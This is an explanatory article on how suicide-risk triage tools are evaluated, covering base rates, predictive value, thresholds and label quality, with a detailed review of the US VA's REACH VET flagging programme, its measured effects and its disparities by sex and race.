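# Automated triage in suicide prevention: what the published evaluations show, and what they imply for AI chatbots

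## What triage tools do and how they are judged

A triage tool in suicide prevention is software that ranks or flags people by estimated suicide risk, so that staff reach some of them sooner or give them more care. Crisis lines, health systems and social media platforms have used such tools since the 2010s, for similar reasons. More people may need attention than staff can attend to, and the order in which staff reach them can matter a great deal. The tool is usually a statistical or machine learning model, fitted to past cases, that turns new information about a person into a score. Staff decide which scores are high enough to act on, or managers set a rule for this.

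### A queue, a patient list and a stream of posts

On a crisis line, the tool uses people's opening messages to rank those waiting to text or chat with a counsellor, and a flag moves someone up the queue. Without such a tool, many services answer in order of arrival, which, as *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* points out, can leave an urgent message waiting behind less urgent ones. In 2020 the US National Suicide Prevention Lifeline could respond to only about 30% of incoming chats and 56% of texts. Everyone in the queue has asked for help, so the main harm of a false alarm is that other people wait longer, and some of them may give up when the line cannot answer everyone.

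A health system ranks its patients by estimated suicide risk, using diagnoses, prescriptions, past visits and sometimes the free text of clinicians' notes. Most of these patients have not mentioned suicide that week. When the tool flags a patient, a clinician typically asks further questions or writes a safety plan with the patient, which is a short plan of what to do and whom to contact in a crisis. Managers decide how high a score must be to trigger a flag. *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction* describes US health system leaders choosing among thresholds at the 99th, 95th, 90th and 75th percentiles of the risk score, and weighing accuracy against how many patients their staff can handle and how well the planned intervention works.

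On a platform, the tool scores individual posts rather than the people who write them, using the words of the post and whatever surrounds it. Human reviewers may then show the user a helpline number or, if the danger looks immediate, ask the emergency services for a wellness check, which is a visit by police or other emergency staff. The user has not asked the platform for an assessment and may not know that one took place, but a false alarm can bring police to their home.

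### Predicting an event and recognising a disclosure

Tools built on health records mostly do risk prediction, which means estimating whether someone will attempt or die by suicide in a coming period. Tools that read posts and crisis messages mostly do disclosure detection, which means recognising that someone is expressing suicidal thoughts or intent now. Evaluators can check a disclosure detector by having competent readers look for such thoughts or intent in the same text, but they can check a prediction only by finding out what happened to the person.

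People often mistake results for recognising suicidal posts for results for predicting suicide attempts. If a model correctly recognises 95% of suicidal posts, that figure measures how well it classifies text. It doesn't show how many of the people who wrote them later made an attempt.

*Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) pooled 71 studies that had recorded whether people expressed suicidal thoughts and whether they later died by suicide. About 60% of those who died had not expressed such thoughts when assessed. Among people who had expressed them, 1.7% died by suicide over an average follow-up of nine years. Outside psychiatric care, the figure was 0.3%. The studies varied widely, so the pooled figures are rough, but even a tool that detected every disclosure would miss many future deaths, and most of the people it flagged would not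 die by suicide. Asking how often people have suicidal thoughts helps, but only partly. *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* notes that the 6% of patients who report such thoughts on most days account for only 35% of attempts and deaths.

Disclosure still matters. McHugh and colleagues hold that every patient who expresses suicidal thoughts needs a careful clinical assessment, whatever the odds of a later death. But if someone says they are suicidal, gets help and lives, flagging them counts as a success for a tool that detects disclosure and as a false alarm for one that predicts death.

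Researchers sometimes cannot tell whether their own algorithm is classifying past events or predicting future ones. *Identification of suicidal behavior among psychiatrically hospitalized adolescents*, a study of hospital records, acknowledges this problem, which arose because the dates of the suicide attempts were missing. In work on social media, *Beyond the Flag* (2026) observes that "suicide content detection" is used both for grading how harmful a post is to its readers and for grading how much danger its author is in. A vivid account of an old crisis might upset readers though its author is now well, while a quiet farewell might not upset them though its author is in danger.

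Many services and researchers use the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS), a standard set of questions about suicidal thoughts and behaviour. *Screening and Assessment for Psychological Distress among Burn Survivors* reports that a typical interview takes about five minutes, that the scale has more than 140 translations, and that some researchers doubt it is a gold standard. The screening version asks about the past month in five steps, from a wish to be dead, through active thoughts, up to intent with a plan. A further item covers recent suicidal behaviour. The guidelines rate risk as low if the highest "yes" is at the first or second step, moderate if it is at the third, and high if the person reports intent, a plan or recent suicidal behaviour. These categories are predictions based on what the person discloses. Researchers have also adapted the scale's levels to label text.

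### What the labels record

Developers train a model on examples that somebody has already labeled as cases or non-cases. Any errors in the labels pass into the tool, and because evaluators usually test it against labels of the same kind, these errors tend not to show up in the results.

Even death by suicide is an imperfect label, because an official has to decide that the death was a suicide. *How many people die by suicide each year?* (Meda, Angelozzi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that suicides are underreported by about 18% worldwide and 11.5% in high-income countries. *Race/ethnicity and potential suicide misclassification* examined some 106,000 US deaths from 2003 to 2005 that officials had recorded either as suicide or as injury of undetermined intent. After adjustment for other characteristics, the odds of an "undetermined" ruling were 2.4 times as high for Black people as for White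 people, and 1.2 times as high for Hispanic people. If some of those undetermined deaths were suicides, a model trained on such records will count people who died by suicide as safe, and it will do so more often for Black patients.

Suicide deaths are also few. In *The ‘double whammy’ of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction*, Fanshawe and Fazel (2021) give a rule of thumb of at least ten outcome events for every risk factor examined, and cite a machine learning study that examined 2,978 risk factors with 222 events. Developers therefore often use suicide attempts as the outcome, because they are more common.

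A suicide attempt is usually recorded as a billing code. Gabella, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-site medical record review for validation of intentional self-harm coding*, checked emergency department charts in three US states and found that a physician's diagnosis supported 90% to 97% of the self-harm codes. But the codes did not reliably distinguish suicide attempts from self-harm without intent to die. Missing codes are a bigger problem. *Screening pregnant women for suicidal behavior in electronic medical records* found that searching only the diagnosis codes in one hospital system's records would have missed nearly half of the confirmed suicidal behaviour among pregnant women. There is also no code when someone survives an attempt and never seeks care. A model trained on these codes therefore learns to predict only attempts that reached a hospital and that a clinician described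 in terms that led to a self-harm code.

Human ratings have a different weakness, because raters can agree and still be wrong about what happens next. At Sahar, an Israeli crisis chat service, trained volunteers label each conversation as it happens, and for *Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning* three clinical psychologists reviewed 600 of those sessions. Such a review can only establish whether experts and volunteers read a conversation the same way. Clinicians often fail to predict self-harm, and *Development and validation of the Durham Risk Score* cites a meta-analysis in which their predictions identified only 31% of patients who later harmed themselves. Some research labels come from people with much less expertise. For *Detection of Suicidal Risk on Social Media* (2025), one faculty member and four undergraduates, all in computer science,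 labelled 2,499 Reddit posts. Labels drawn from clinical notes also depend on the clinician's judgment, and *Before the Labels* (Garg, Rao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single label in one widely studied dataset covers notes that differ in timing, negation and certainty.

Some crisis line studies use an emergency dispatch as the label. *Text Psychometrics* (Low, Mair and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure at Crisis Text Line, a US text-message counselling service. Counsellors ask in turn about suicidal thoughts, a plan, access to means, and whether the texter might act within 48 hours. If the risk seems high, they bring in a supervisor, who may contact local emergency services when the texter is in immediate danger and cannot make a safety plan or calm down. The label therefore records a decision, and a texter in grave danger whom a skilled counsellor manages to calm gets no dispatch.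 The study also compared dispatches only with conversations in which the texter had suicidal thoughts but no plan, means or timeframe, which leaves out the hard cases in between. Mentions of the police were among the strongest predictors of a dispatch, possibly because the counsellor and texter were already discussing a visit.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose a health system has 100,000 patients, of whom 50 will attempt suicide in the next 90 days. The base rate, which is the share of a population that has the outcome during the period studied, is 0.05%.

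If the system used a tool with 50% sensitivity and 95% specificity, staff would receive roughly 5,020 flags, of which 25 would be true cases. Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool flags, so it would flag 25 of the 50 and miss the other 25, its false negatives. Specificity is the share of people without the outcome whom the tool leaves unflagged, so it would wrongly flag 5% of the other 99,950, or about 5,000. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who go on to have the outcome, would be about 0.5%.

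At that rate, a tool flags about 200 people for every true case among them. Studies of suicide prediction often call this number the "number needed to screen", though elsewhere in medicine the phrase usually means the number of people a programme must screen to prevent one death.

There is a shorter route to the same answer, through the likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity). Here it is 0.50 / 0.05, or 10. The rule is:

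odds after a flag = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Before the flag, the odds of an attempt are 50 to 99,950, or about 1 to 2,000. A flag multiplies those odds by 10, to about 1 to 200. A flagged patient is ten times as likely as the average patient to make an attempt, but the risk is still low. Of the roughly 95,000 unflagged patients, 25 will make an attempt, or 1 in 3,800, compared with 1 in 2,000 of all patients. The absence of a flag therefore roughly halves the risk but does not rule out an attempt.

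(Plain percentage correct is useless here, incidentally. A tool that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.95% of these patients.)

PPV depends heavily on where a service uses the tool, because the formula starts from the odds before the flag. In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) calculated PPV for a likelihood ratio of 10, slightly above the 6.5 to 9.9 they found when they pooled published models. PPV was 0.1% for suicide in the general population over a year (base rate 0.01%), 17% for suicide in the year after hospital treatment for self-harm (base rate 2%), and 66% for repeat self-harm in that same group (base rate 16%). Fanshawe and Fazel calculate that a tool would need a likelihood ratio of 99 for its flag to raise a person's estimated risk from 1% to 50%.

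A high base rate can also make a weak result look strong. Some case-control studies assemble equal numbers of people who did and did not have the outcome, which makes the base rate 50%. In such a sample, the invented tool above would have a PPV of 91%. PPV also depends on the length of the prediction window. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization* flagged the 5% of patients with the highest scores and found a PPV of 0.2% for suicide within seven days and 1.6% within 180 days, although sensitivity was similar. Two PPVs are comparable only if the population, the outcome and the window match.

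### Moving the threshold

The threshold is the score above which a person counts as flagged. Suppose the invented health system tries three settings of the same tool.

| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | People flagged | True cases flagged | Cases missed | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20% | 99% | 1,010 | 10 | 40 | 1.0% |
| Middle | 50% | 95% | 5,020 | 25 | 25 | 0.5% |
| Loose | 80% | 75% | 25,030 | 40 | 10 | 0.16% |

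The strict setting gives staff a list short enough to work through but misses four in five attempts. The loose setting catches most attempts but requires staff to follow up a quarter of all patients. A better model would reduce both missed attempts and false alarms, whereas moving the threshold reduces one by increasing the other. *Improving risk prediction for target subpopulations* shows the same trade-off in a real tool. It tested a model on about 7,600 patients with multiple sclerosis, 52 of whom showed suicidal behaviour. At 90% specificity, the model identified 19 of the 52 and raised 751 false alarms. At 48% specificity, it identified 47 and raised 3,914.

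The AUC, or area under the curve, summarizes a tool's performance across all possible thresholds. It is the probability that the tool scores a random person with the outcome higher than a random person without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC does not depend on the base rate, so a tool can have a respectable AUC and a tiny PPV. The three settings in the table imply an AUC of about 0.82, which is also the median for newly developed models in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), a review that covered 167 of them.

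AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk. Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed risk: of all the people to whom a tool assigns a 2% risk, about 2 in 100 should have the outcome. A tool could rank everyone perfectly and still overstate every risk tenfold. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, argue that calibration matters more than critics and developers have allowed, because a clinician who trusts a badly calibrated number will treat too many people or too few. They also argue that researchers should judge a model by AUC and calibration before anyone sets a threshold, since the right threshold depends on the decision. That is reasonable, but a service that acts on flags must eventually choose a threshold, and its staff then have to work with the resulting PPV. The 2025 review found that developers had assessed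 calibration for only 15 of the 167 models, and that researchers had tested only 14 on a separate population.

### Four questions for a deployed tool

How accurate a tool is makes up one question about it. Three more concern equity, staff response and outcomes.

A tool is equitable if it works equally well for different groups. Its sensitivity can be much lower for one group than for the population as a whole, so evaluators need to calculate the measures for each group separately. Even then, the results can be misleading if officials are less likely to record one group's suicides as suicides, because the measured sensitivity for that group covers only the recorded ones.

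Staff response means what people do with a flag, including overriding it by not acting on a flag or by acting without one. Bjureberg, Dahlin and colleagues (2022), in *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale Screen Version*, followed 18,684 patients who came to Stockholm's psychiatric emergency department, where staff asked patients the C-SSRS screening questions on arrival. The answers were somewhat predictive, with an AUC of 0.72 for suicide within a week and 0.62 within a year. Staff admitted 51% of the patients the scale placed at high risk and 28% of those it placed at low risk. Some of those overrides were surely sensible, since a clinician in the room knows things that six questions do not capture. Others may come from fatigue, since at 200 flags per true case, a nurse could follow up flags for months without finding a true case.

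Whether a flag is worth acting on depends on the action. Whiting and Fazel (2019), in *How accurate are suicide risk prediction models?*, draw a comparison with statins. Guidelines suggest considering statins at a 7.5% risk of a cardiovascular event, and at that risk more than 90 of every 100 people treated would have had no event anyway. Doctors accept this because statins do little harm. A friendly phone call also does little harm, unlike compulsory admission. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* reports that critics of these models fear needless intrusion or coercion for people who are wrongly flagged, and false reassurance about those who are missed.

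Statisticians put this trade-off into a single figure, net benefit:

net benefit = true positives − false positives × t / (1 − t)

Here t is the lowest risk at which the action seems worth taking. For the invented tool at its middle setting, suppose a phone call is worthwhile for anyone whose risk is at least 1 in 500. The 5,000 false alarms then offset the benefit of about 10 true cases, leaving a net benefit of 15. Suppose instead that the action is burdensome and justified only when the risk is at least 1 in 100. The false alarms now offset the benefit of about 50 true cases, the net benefit is −25, and the health system would do better to flag nobody. *Suicide prediction models* (2019), a critical review of the field, recommends judging tools in this way, for one specific decision at a time. It adds that the value of better tools was still unknown, because evidence that the preventive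 interventions work was lacking.

Because of that last gap, good accuracy does not show that fewer people come to harm. In the earlier example, 25 of the 5,020 flags were true cases. If staff act on 60% of flags, they reach 15 of those 25 people. If their help prevents one in five attempts among those 15, it prevents three of the 50 attempts that would otherwise have happened. If clinicians were already helping those 15 people, the flags add nothing. Successful help can even make a tool look less accurate, because a flagged patient whom staff help in time is recorded as a false alarm.

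A trial with conventional statistical power would need about 200,000 flagged patients in each arm to detect an effect of that size, a drop from 25 attempts to 22 among every 5,020 flagged patients. Researchers can reduce that number by choosing a group at higher risk, a more common outcome or a stronger intervention, but they still have to compare people whose clinicians had the tool with similar people whose clinicians did not. As of March 2024, Seyedsalehi and Fazel knew of no such study for any suicide prediction model.

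## The US veterans' health system and its monthly risk flags

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs the country's largest integrated health system. Since 2017, its REACH VET programme (Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment) has used a statistical model to choose patients for extra attention because of suicide risk. VA says it was the first health system to use suicide prediction to guide clinical care.

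VA already had a crisis line, suicide prevention coordinators and a warning flag that clinicians could place on a patient's record. These mostly depend on a patient disclosing suicide risk or a clinician noticing it. McCarthy, in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, a set of slides on VA's prevention work, reports that 72% of screened patients who died by suicide had screened negative for suicidal thoughts. A model built on health records doesn't depend on disclosure, so it might find some of the people screening misses.

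### From health record to phone call

Researchers at VA and the National Institute of Mental Health began work on the model in 2013. Their first version used 381 variables, and patients in its top 0.1% died by suicide at 30 times the average rate for VA patients. A model that large caused computing problems, so Ronald Kessler, a professor of health care policy at Harvard, helped VA shrink it. He used penalised regression, which pushes the weights of unhelpful variables to zero. The smaller model had 61 variables and did about as well as the larger one. Kessler explained in Government Executive's *Inside VA’s yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025) that adding variables improves accuracy at first, but accuracy then levels off and eventually falls.

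It is a logistic regression, which has this form:

log odds of suicide = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₆₁x₆₁

Each x is a fact from the patient's record, such as whether they attempted suicide in the past month, and each b is a fixed weight that the developers estimated from past cases. A positive weight raises the patient's score, and a negative one lowers it.

GAO's *Veteran Suicide* (2022), a review by the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, lists all 61 variables. They include suicide attempts in the past one, six and 18 months, diagnoses such as depression and chronic pain, homelessness, prescriptions, emergency visits, recent discharge from a psychiatric ward, age, sex, race and marital status. Some look odd, such as a statin prescription or the number of days the patient used VA care in the month seven months earlier. VA warns against reading the variables as causes. The method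 selects a small combination that predicts well, so it may drop a real risk factor because other variables already carry the same information.

Every month VA scores the suicide risk of each patient who has used its care in the past two years and flags the top 0.1% at each facility. Because the threshold is a rank within the facility rather than a fixed level of risk, a score that leads to a flag at one hospital might not at another. The number of flags at a facility depends on how many patients it has, regardless of how many are in danger. In June 2021, the model flagged between 16 and 46 veterans at each of the seven facilities GAO visited.

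A REACH VET coordinator at the facility opens the list on a dashboard and has a week to find a suitable clinician for each newly flagged veteran, usually someone who already treats them. The clinician has the following week to check the record for gaps in care, such as missed appointments or a specialist the patient should have seen, and then contact the veteran. VA tells clinicians to inform veterans that they are at increased statistical risk and to discuss what further care might help. It recommends measures such as a safety plan but does not require any particular one, and it provides no script for the conversation. If the model flags the same veteran again the next month, the clinician decides whether to contact them again.

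### What staff did with the flags

At first, clinicians acknowledged only about half the flags. *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) covers the rollout from March 2017 to December 2018, and McCarthy's slides give figures for September 2021.

| Step | March 2017 | December 2018 | September 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
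| Coordinator acknowledged the flag | 86.6% | 97.9% | 100% |
| Clinician acknowledged the flag | 50.5% | 90.7% | 99% |
| Clinician reviewed the patient's care | 46.1% | 87.5% | 99% |
| Clinician tried to contact the patient | 43.2% | 85.5% | 99% |
| Attempts at contact that succeeded | 74.0% | 71.0% | 89% |

The last row counts only patients staff tried to contact. Of all the patients the model flagged, staff reached about 32% in March 2017, 61% in December 2018 and 88% in September 2021.

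Those compliance rates are high for any clinical programme. To achieve them, VA tracked each step on the dashboard and gave extra help to facilities that fell behind. Landes (2024) evaluated that help at 23 facilities that had missed their targets. All the measures improved over time, but the help significantly improved only attempts at outreach.

The percentages come from notes that staff enter in the record, and a quick call counts the same as a thorough reassessment of a veteran's treatment. Some coordinators told Government Executive that large caseloads and small teams made it hard to keep trying to reach veterans who did not respond.

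It is harder to establish whether clinicians learned anything new from the flags. GAO found that 76% of the 98,814 veterans whom the model flagged between February 2017 and June 2021 had no earlier high-risk warning on their record. But officials at all seven facilities told GAO that they already knew most of the flagged veterans, because those veterans were in care. These findings are compatible, since a patient may see a psychiatrist every week without having the warning on their record. VA's unpublished evaluations suggested that the model may mostly pick out people who already receive VA's most intensive mental health care.

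The model also flags the same veterans repeatedly. Of 351,234 flags in that period, 72% were for veterans it had flagged before, and it flagged more than 1,400 veterans over 20 times each. VA officials were not surprised, because the model uses two years of records, which change little from month to month. One official thought the programme helped most with a different kind of patient, such as someone newly diagnosed with cancer who was often in hospital but had no contact with mental health services.

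VA sensibly concluded that it should aim the outreach at high-risk patients who were disengaging from care. GAO's list of proposed studies included a randomised evaluation of this approach, which would also have tested whether it was safe to skip the review for patients already in close contact with their clinicians.

### Nineteen times the risk, two per cent of the deaths

Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET*, calculated what the model would have scored every VA patient at the start of five months in 2018, then checked who died by suicide in the next 30 days. These are their monthly averages:

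| | Patients | Suicides within 30 days | Suicides per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (top 0.1%) | 6,276 | 3.4 | 54 |
| All VA patients | 6,277,109 | 179 | 2.8 |

The PPV was 0.054%, or about one death for every 1,850 flags. The sensitivity was 1.9%, so 98.1% of the deaths occurred among patients whom the model had not flagged. Yet flagged patients died by suicide at 19.3 times the rate of everyone else. (With only about 17 deaths among flagged patients over the five months, that ratio is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 12 to 31.)

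A group at 19 times the risk can contain so few of the deaths because it is tiny. If f is the share of patients whom a tool flags and r is their risk relative to everyone else's, then:

share of deaths in the flagged group = f × r / (f × r + 1 − f)

With f at 0.001 and r at 19.3, the flagged group accounts for 1.9% of deaths. The other patients outnumber the flagged ones by about a thousand to one, so they account for about 176 deaths a month even though their individual risk is very low. Flagged patients would need 999 times the risk of other patients to account for half the deaths.

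The low PPV is also weaker evidence of a poor model than it first appears, because PPV depends on the length of the list and the follow-up period. Even if the list of 6,276 names had included all 179 people who died in a month, the PPV would have been less than 3%. A longer follow-up period raises the PPV. McCarthy and colleagues counted 84 suicides within six months among 30,288 flagged veterans, or 0.28%. That is roughly one in 360, a serious level of risk by the standards of most medical screening.

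Results were much better when Harris and colleagues counted suicide attempts as well as deaths. About 325 flagged patients a month then attempted or died by suicide, a PPV of 5.2%, and flagged patients had 170 times the risk of others. The flagged group still contained only 14.5% of all people who attempted or died by suicide. A recent attempt is one of the model's main inputs, and it predicts another attempt well. Some of the improvement may also come from how clinicians record attempts. If a follow-up visit for last month's attempt carries an attempt code, the same event could count as both a predictor and an outcome.

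VA staff were already acting on flags in 2018, which may have made the model look less accurate, though Harris and colleagues think this effect was small. They also seem to have taken the top 0.1% of all patients instead of the top 0.1% at each facility, so their flagged group may differ slightly from the group the VA actually flagged.

If VA flagged more patients, it could reach more of those who will die by suicide. *Characterizing veteran suicide decedents that were not classified as high suicide risk* quotes the model's developers as saying that the top 5% of patients account for 24% of suicides over a year. But 5% of VA patients is more than 300,000 people, fifty times as many as are on the present list, and their average risk is lower. *Enhancing personalized suicide risk prediction for VA patients* (Dimambro, Levy and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,842 patients who died by suicide in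 2017 and 2018 and had clinical notes from their last month. Only 13.7% had been in the top 1% of scores, while 35.8% had been in the lower three quarters, too low for any workable threshold on this model to flag them.

Kessler instead favours applying a newer model to patients who have recently been in hospital. Kessler told Government Executive that this would reach three times as many of the people who later die by suicide, with the same staff effort. The gain is plausible because the suicide rate is higher in that group, but VA would no longer find at-risk patients who had not recently been in hospital, which was part of the reason for scoring every patient.

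### Measuring the programme's effect

Patients usually enter the top 0.1% after a bad period, such as a suicide attempt followed by a psychiatric admission. Their next six months will often be better even without extra care, a pattern statisticians call regression to the mean. Simply comparing flagged patients before and after their flag would therefore make almost any programme look effective.

McCarthy and colleagues addressed this with a "triple differences" design. For 40,816 veterans who entered the top 0.1% between March 2017 and December 2018, they measured how each outcome changed between the six months before the flag and the six months after. They did the same for 48,779 veterans who scored just too low for a flag, between the top 0.1% and the top 0.3%. Subtracting one change from the other removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups in those years, such as a new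 VA policy on emergency care.

But patients with the very highest scores may recover faster than those just below them even without a programme. So the researchers ran the model on records from March 2014 to December 2015, before the programme existed, to find the patients it would have flagged and those whose scores fell just below the cutoff. The difference in improvement between these two groups shows how much faster the top group improves without the programme. The researchers subtracted this from the difference after the programme began to estimate the programme's effect. They included every patient the model flagged, whether or not staff reached them.

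Some measures of care improved modestly. By this method, flagged veterans completed on average about 0.3 more outpatient appointments over six months than they otherwise would have, and missed a slightly smaller share of their appointments. Psychiatric admissions fell by 0.08 per person and days with an emergency visit by 0.03. Among veterans without a recent safety plan, the share who received one rose by 7.7 percentage points after adjustment for age and sex. The number of outpatient mental health visits did not change significantly.

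These results are plausible and roughly what a phone call and a review of someone's care might achieve. They also come from a period when the programme was only partly working, since staff reached a third of flagged patients in its first month.

### The fall in recorded suicide attempts

VA officials most often cite the result on suicide attempts. Here is the calculation, in percentage points, for the share of patients with at least one recorded attempt:

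| | Change in top 0.1% | Change in next tier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme period, 2017–2018 | −10 | −4 | −6 |
| Earlier period, 2014–2015 | −7 | −3 | −4 |
| Triple difference | | | −2 |

After adjusting for age and sex, McCarthy and colleagues obtained a larger figure of −5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −6 to −3. They describe this as "a 5% reduction in the probability" of a recorded attempt, a phrase that others have repeated and that is easy to misread as a relative reduction. If 20% of patients would otherwise have had a recorded attempt, a reduction of five percentage points would bring that down to 15%, while a relative reduction of 5% would bring it down to 19%. The claimed effect is therefore large. Among the 40,816 flagged veterans, it would mean about 2,000 fewer people with a recorded attempt in six months, compared with about 800 using the unadjusted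 figure.

The adjustment makes a surprisingly large difference. The design compares each person with themselves six months earlier, and the researchers used each person's age and sex on a single date, so adding them to a simple linear model would not change the estimate. The difference more likely comes from the type of model. For yes-or-no outcomes, McCarthy and colleagues used binomial or Poisson models, which usually work with ratios, and then converted the results into absolute differences. Those results can differ from plain subtraction when groups start from different levels. The estimate for new safety plans, another yes-or-no outcome, also doubled with adjustment, from 3.6 to 7.7 points. The −2 figure is safer to quote because it comes from plain subtraction and depends on fewer assumptions.

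Even that figure depends on the groups having moved in parallel before anyone was flagged. If recorded attempts in the top group were already changing differently from those in the comparison groups, the estimate would include a change that was coming without the programme. McCarthy and colleagues tested for this over the two years before patients entered the study. When they compared only two groups, every outcome failed the test except those concerning appointments, so they moved to triple differences. Significant differences in trend still remained for everything except appointments. The researchers describe these remaining differences as close to zero, but an effect of two percentage points is also close to zero.

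The fall of 10 points among flagged veterans could be larger than the earlier fall of 7 either because fewer of them attempted suicide after the flag or because more of them had a recorded attempt before it. If VA facilities had become better at recording attempts by 2017, more patients would have entered the top 0.1% with an attempt on their record, and the fall would have started from a higher rate.

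The data on attempts come from reports by staff at each facility. McCarthy and colleagues argue that staff probably pay closer attention to a patient after a flag and so record more of that patient's attempts, which would make the true benefit larger than the estimate. That is a fair point, but nobody knows how complete the reports are. According to McCarthy's slides, such reports capture only about one in three suicides among VA patients.

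So the programme may well have reduced suicide attempts, but this study cannot show by how much. The National Institute of Mental Health's title, *Study Shows REACH VET Program Effective for Veterans at High Risk*, overstates the evidence.

### Deaths

The 2021 evaluation found no effect on suicide deaths. Within six months, 0.28% of veterans flagged during the programme died by suicide, compared with 0.25% of those the model would have flagged in the earlier period. The study had cause-of-death data for about 150,000 of the people in it, and McCarthy and colleagues calculated that they would have needed data on at least 430,000 to detect a 10% reduction.

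In *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025) extended the study to veterans flagged up to June 2021 and followed them for as long as two years. They used hazard ratios, which compare the rate of death in two groups over time. In the earlier period, patients in the top 0.1% died by suicide within six months at 1.40 times the rate of those in the next tier. During the programme the ratio was 1.65. Dividing the second ratio by the first gives 1.18. A result below 1 would have suggested that the programme was saving lives.

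| Follow-up | Hazard ratio for suicide | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.18 | 0.83 to 1.69 |
| 12 months | 1.25 | 0.94 to 1.67 |
| 24 months | 0.92 | 0.68 to 1.24 |

All three intervals include 1, so Dent and colleagues found no association in either direction. The results for deaths from all external causes and from any cause were all close to 1.

This is weaker evidence of failure than it may sound, because the 24-month interval is compatible with anything from a fall of almost a third in suicides to a rise of almost a quarter. The 12-month interval is less encouraging, since at face value it allows for a fall of at most 6%. But the design again relies on the assumption that nothing else changed the gap between the two tiers, and the researchers acknowledge that they may not have fully accounted for differences in the groups' risk over time.

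Dent and colleagues estimate that they would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference in suicides over 12 months. They had 247,481 with that much follow-up. At the rate the study gathered patients, VA would have to run the programme for more than twenty years to collect enough, without changing the model or the outreach. No other US health system has more patients, so others would probably have to pool their data to find out whether their own flags prevent deaths.

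Dent and colleagues also consider that the programme might really reduce attempts without reducing deaths. Compared with people who survive an attempt, those who die by suicide tend to be older, are more often male and have more physical illness. Outreach that helps prevent nonfatal attempts may do less to prevent deaths.

REACH VET could only have a small effect on VA's overall suicide rate. If outreach had prevented every suicide among flagged patients in the month after their flag, it would have prevented 3.4 of the 179 deaths, though the benefit of a flag may last longer than a month. KTVU's *VA releases annual veteran suicide prevention report, prevention remains top clinical priority* (2026) reports that the suicide rate has fallen among veterans enrolled in VA health care and risen among those who are not. These national trends cannot show whether REACH VET works, because VA runs many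 other prevention programmes for its patients and veterans who enrol differ from those who don't. David Shulkin, who led VA when REACH VET began, told Government Executive that later research had shown it to be saving veterans' lives, but the published studies do not show that.

### Women, race and military sexual trauma

In 2024 Disabled American Veterans, a nonprofit, criticised the model for using male veterans as its baseline. Later that year The Fuller Project, a nonprofit newsroom, obtained documents on the model's variables and published *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help*. The model gave extra weight to being white and male. It also had terms for men who were divorced or widowed, but none for women who were. It did not include military sexual trauma, which one in three women and one in 50 men report to their VA clinicians, or violence by a partner.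 The suicide rate among women veterans had risen by 24% between 2020 and 2021, about four times the rise among men.

VA responded that the model's variables reflect the data. Matthew Miller, its director of suicide prevention, told The Fuller Project that the developers had considered military sexual trauma along with hundreds of other variables, and that it was not among the most powerful predictors. Divorce and widowhood predicted suicide in men but not in women. A VA spokesperson denied that the tool prioritised men, but confirmed to Nextgov/FCW that "being male does have a positive value" (*VA is updating its AI suicide risk model to reach more women*, 2024). The spokesperson also said VA had tested the model for fairness. VA declined to give The Fuller Project data on whom the model flagged.

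Men die by suicide at a higher rate than women, and a model that ignored sex would rank patients less accurately. But most VA patients are men, so a method that selects the best predictors across all patients will favour those that work for men. A factor that strongly predicts suicide in a small group adds little to overall accuracy, so the method can drop it even if it would help to identify the women in most danger.

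None of these studies reports the model's sensitivity for women and men separately, which would be helpful to know but hard to measure. If about 4% of the 179 monthly suicides are among women, as in Dimambro and colleagues' sample, and the model flags 2% of those women, it would correctly flag fewer than two women a year.

Dimambro and colleagues provide an indirect check. They matched each patient who died with up to five living patients at the same facility who had the same REACH VET percentile. If patients with the same score had the same risk, each group would make up about the same share of the patients who died as of the living patients.

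| | Share of those who died | Share of living patients with matching scores |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 4.2% | 7.7% |
| Black patients | 5.4% | 11.7% |
| Patients with recorded military sexual trauma | 4.4% | 6.2% |

So women were less likely to die by suicide than men with the same score, which suggests that the model overstated women's risk of death relative to men's. Women made up 7% of the veterans flagged in the 2021 evaluation and a smaller share of the deaths. On this evidence, the model did not flag too few women as a group, if the aim is to prevent deaths. Military sexual trauma may have been less common among the veterans who died simply because fewer of them were women.

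This doesn't fully answer the criticism, because the comparison cannot show whether the model ranks women correctly against one another, which is where the missing variables would matter most. Men also make up a larger share of those who die by suicide than of those who survive an attempt, so a model trained on deaths will tend to flag more men than one trained on attempts would. Critics who want more women flagged may in effect be asking VA to give nonfatal attempts more weight, which is reasonable but different from saying the model is inaccurate.

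The gap by race is in the same direction and larger. Black patients were much less likely to have a death recorded as suicide than other patients with the same score. Some of this gap may come from how deaths are recorded, since officials more often leave the intent undetermined when a Black person dies. Models from large US health plans also have racial gaps.

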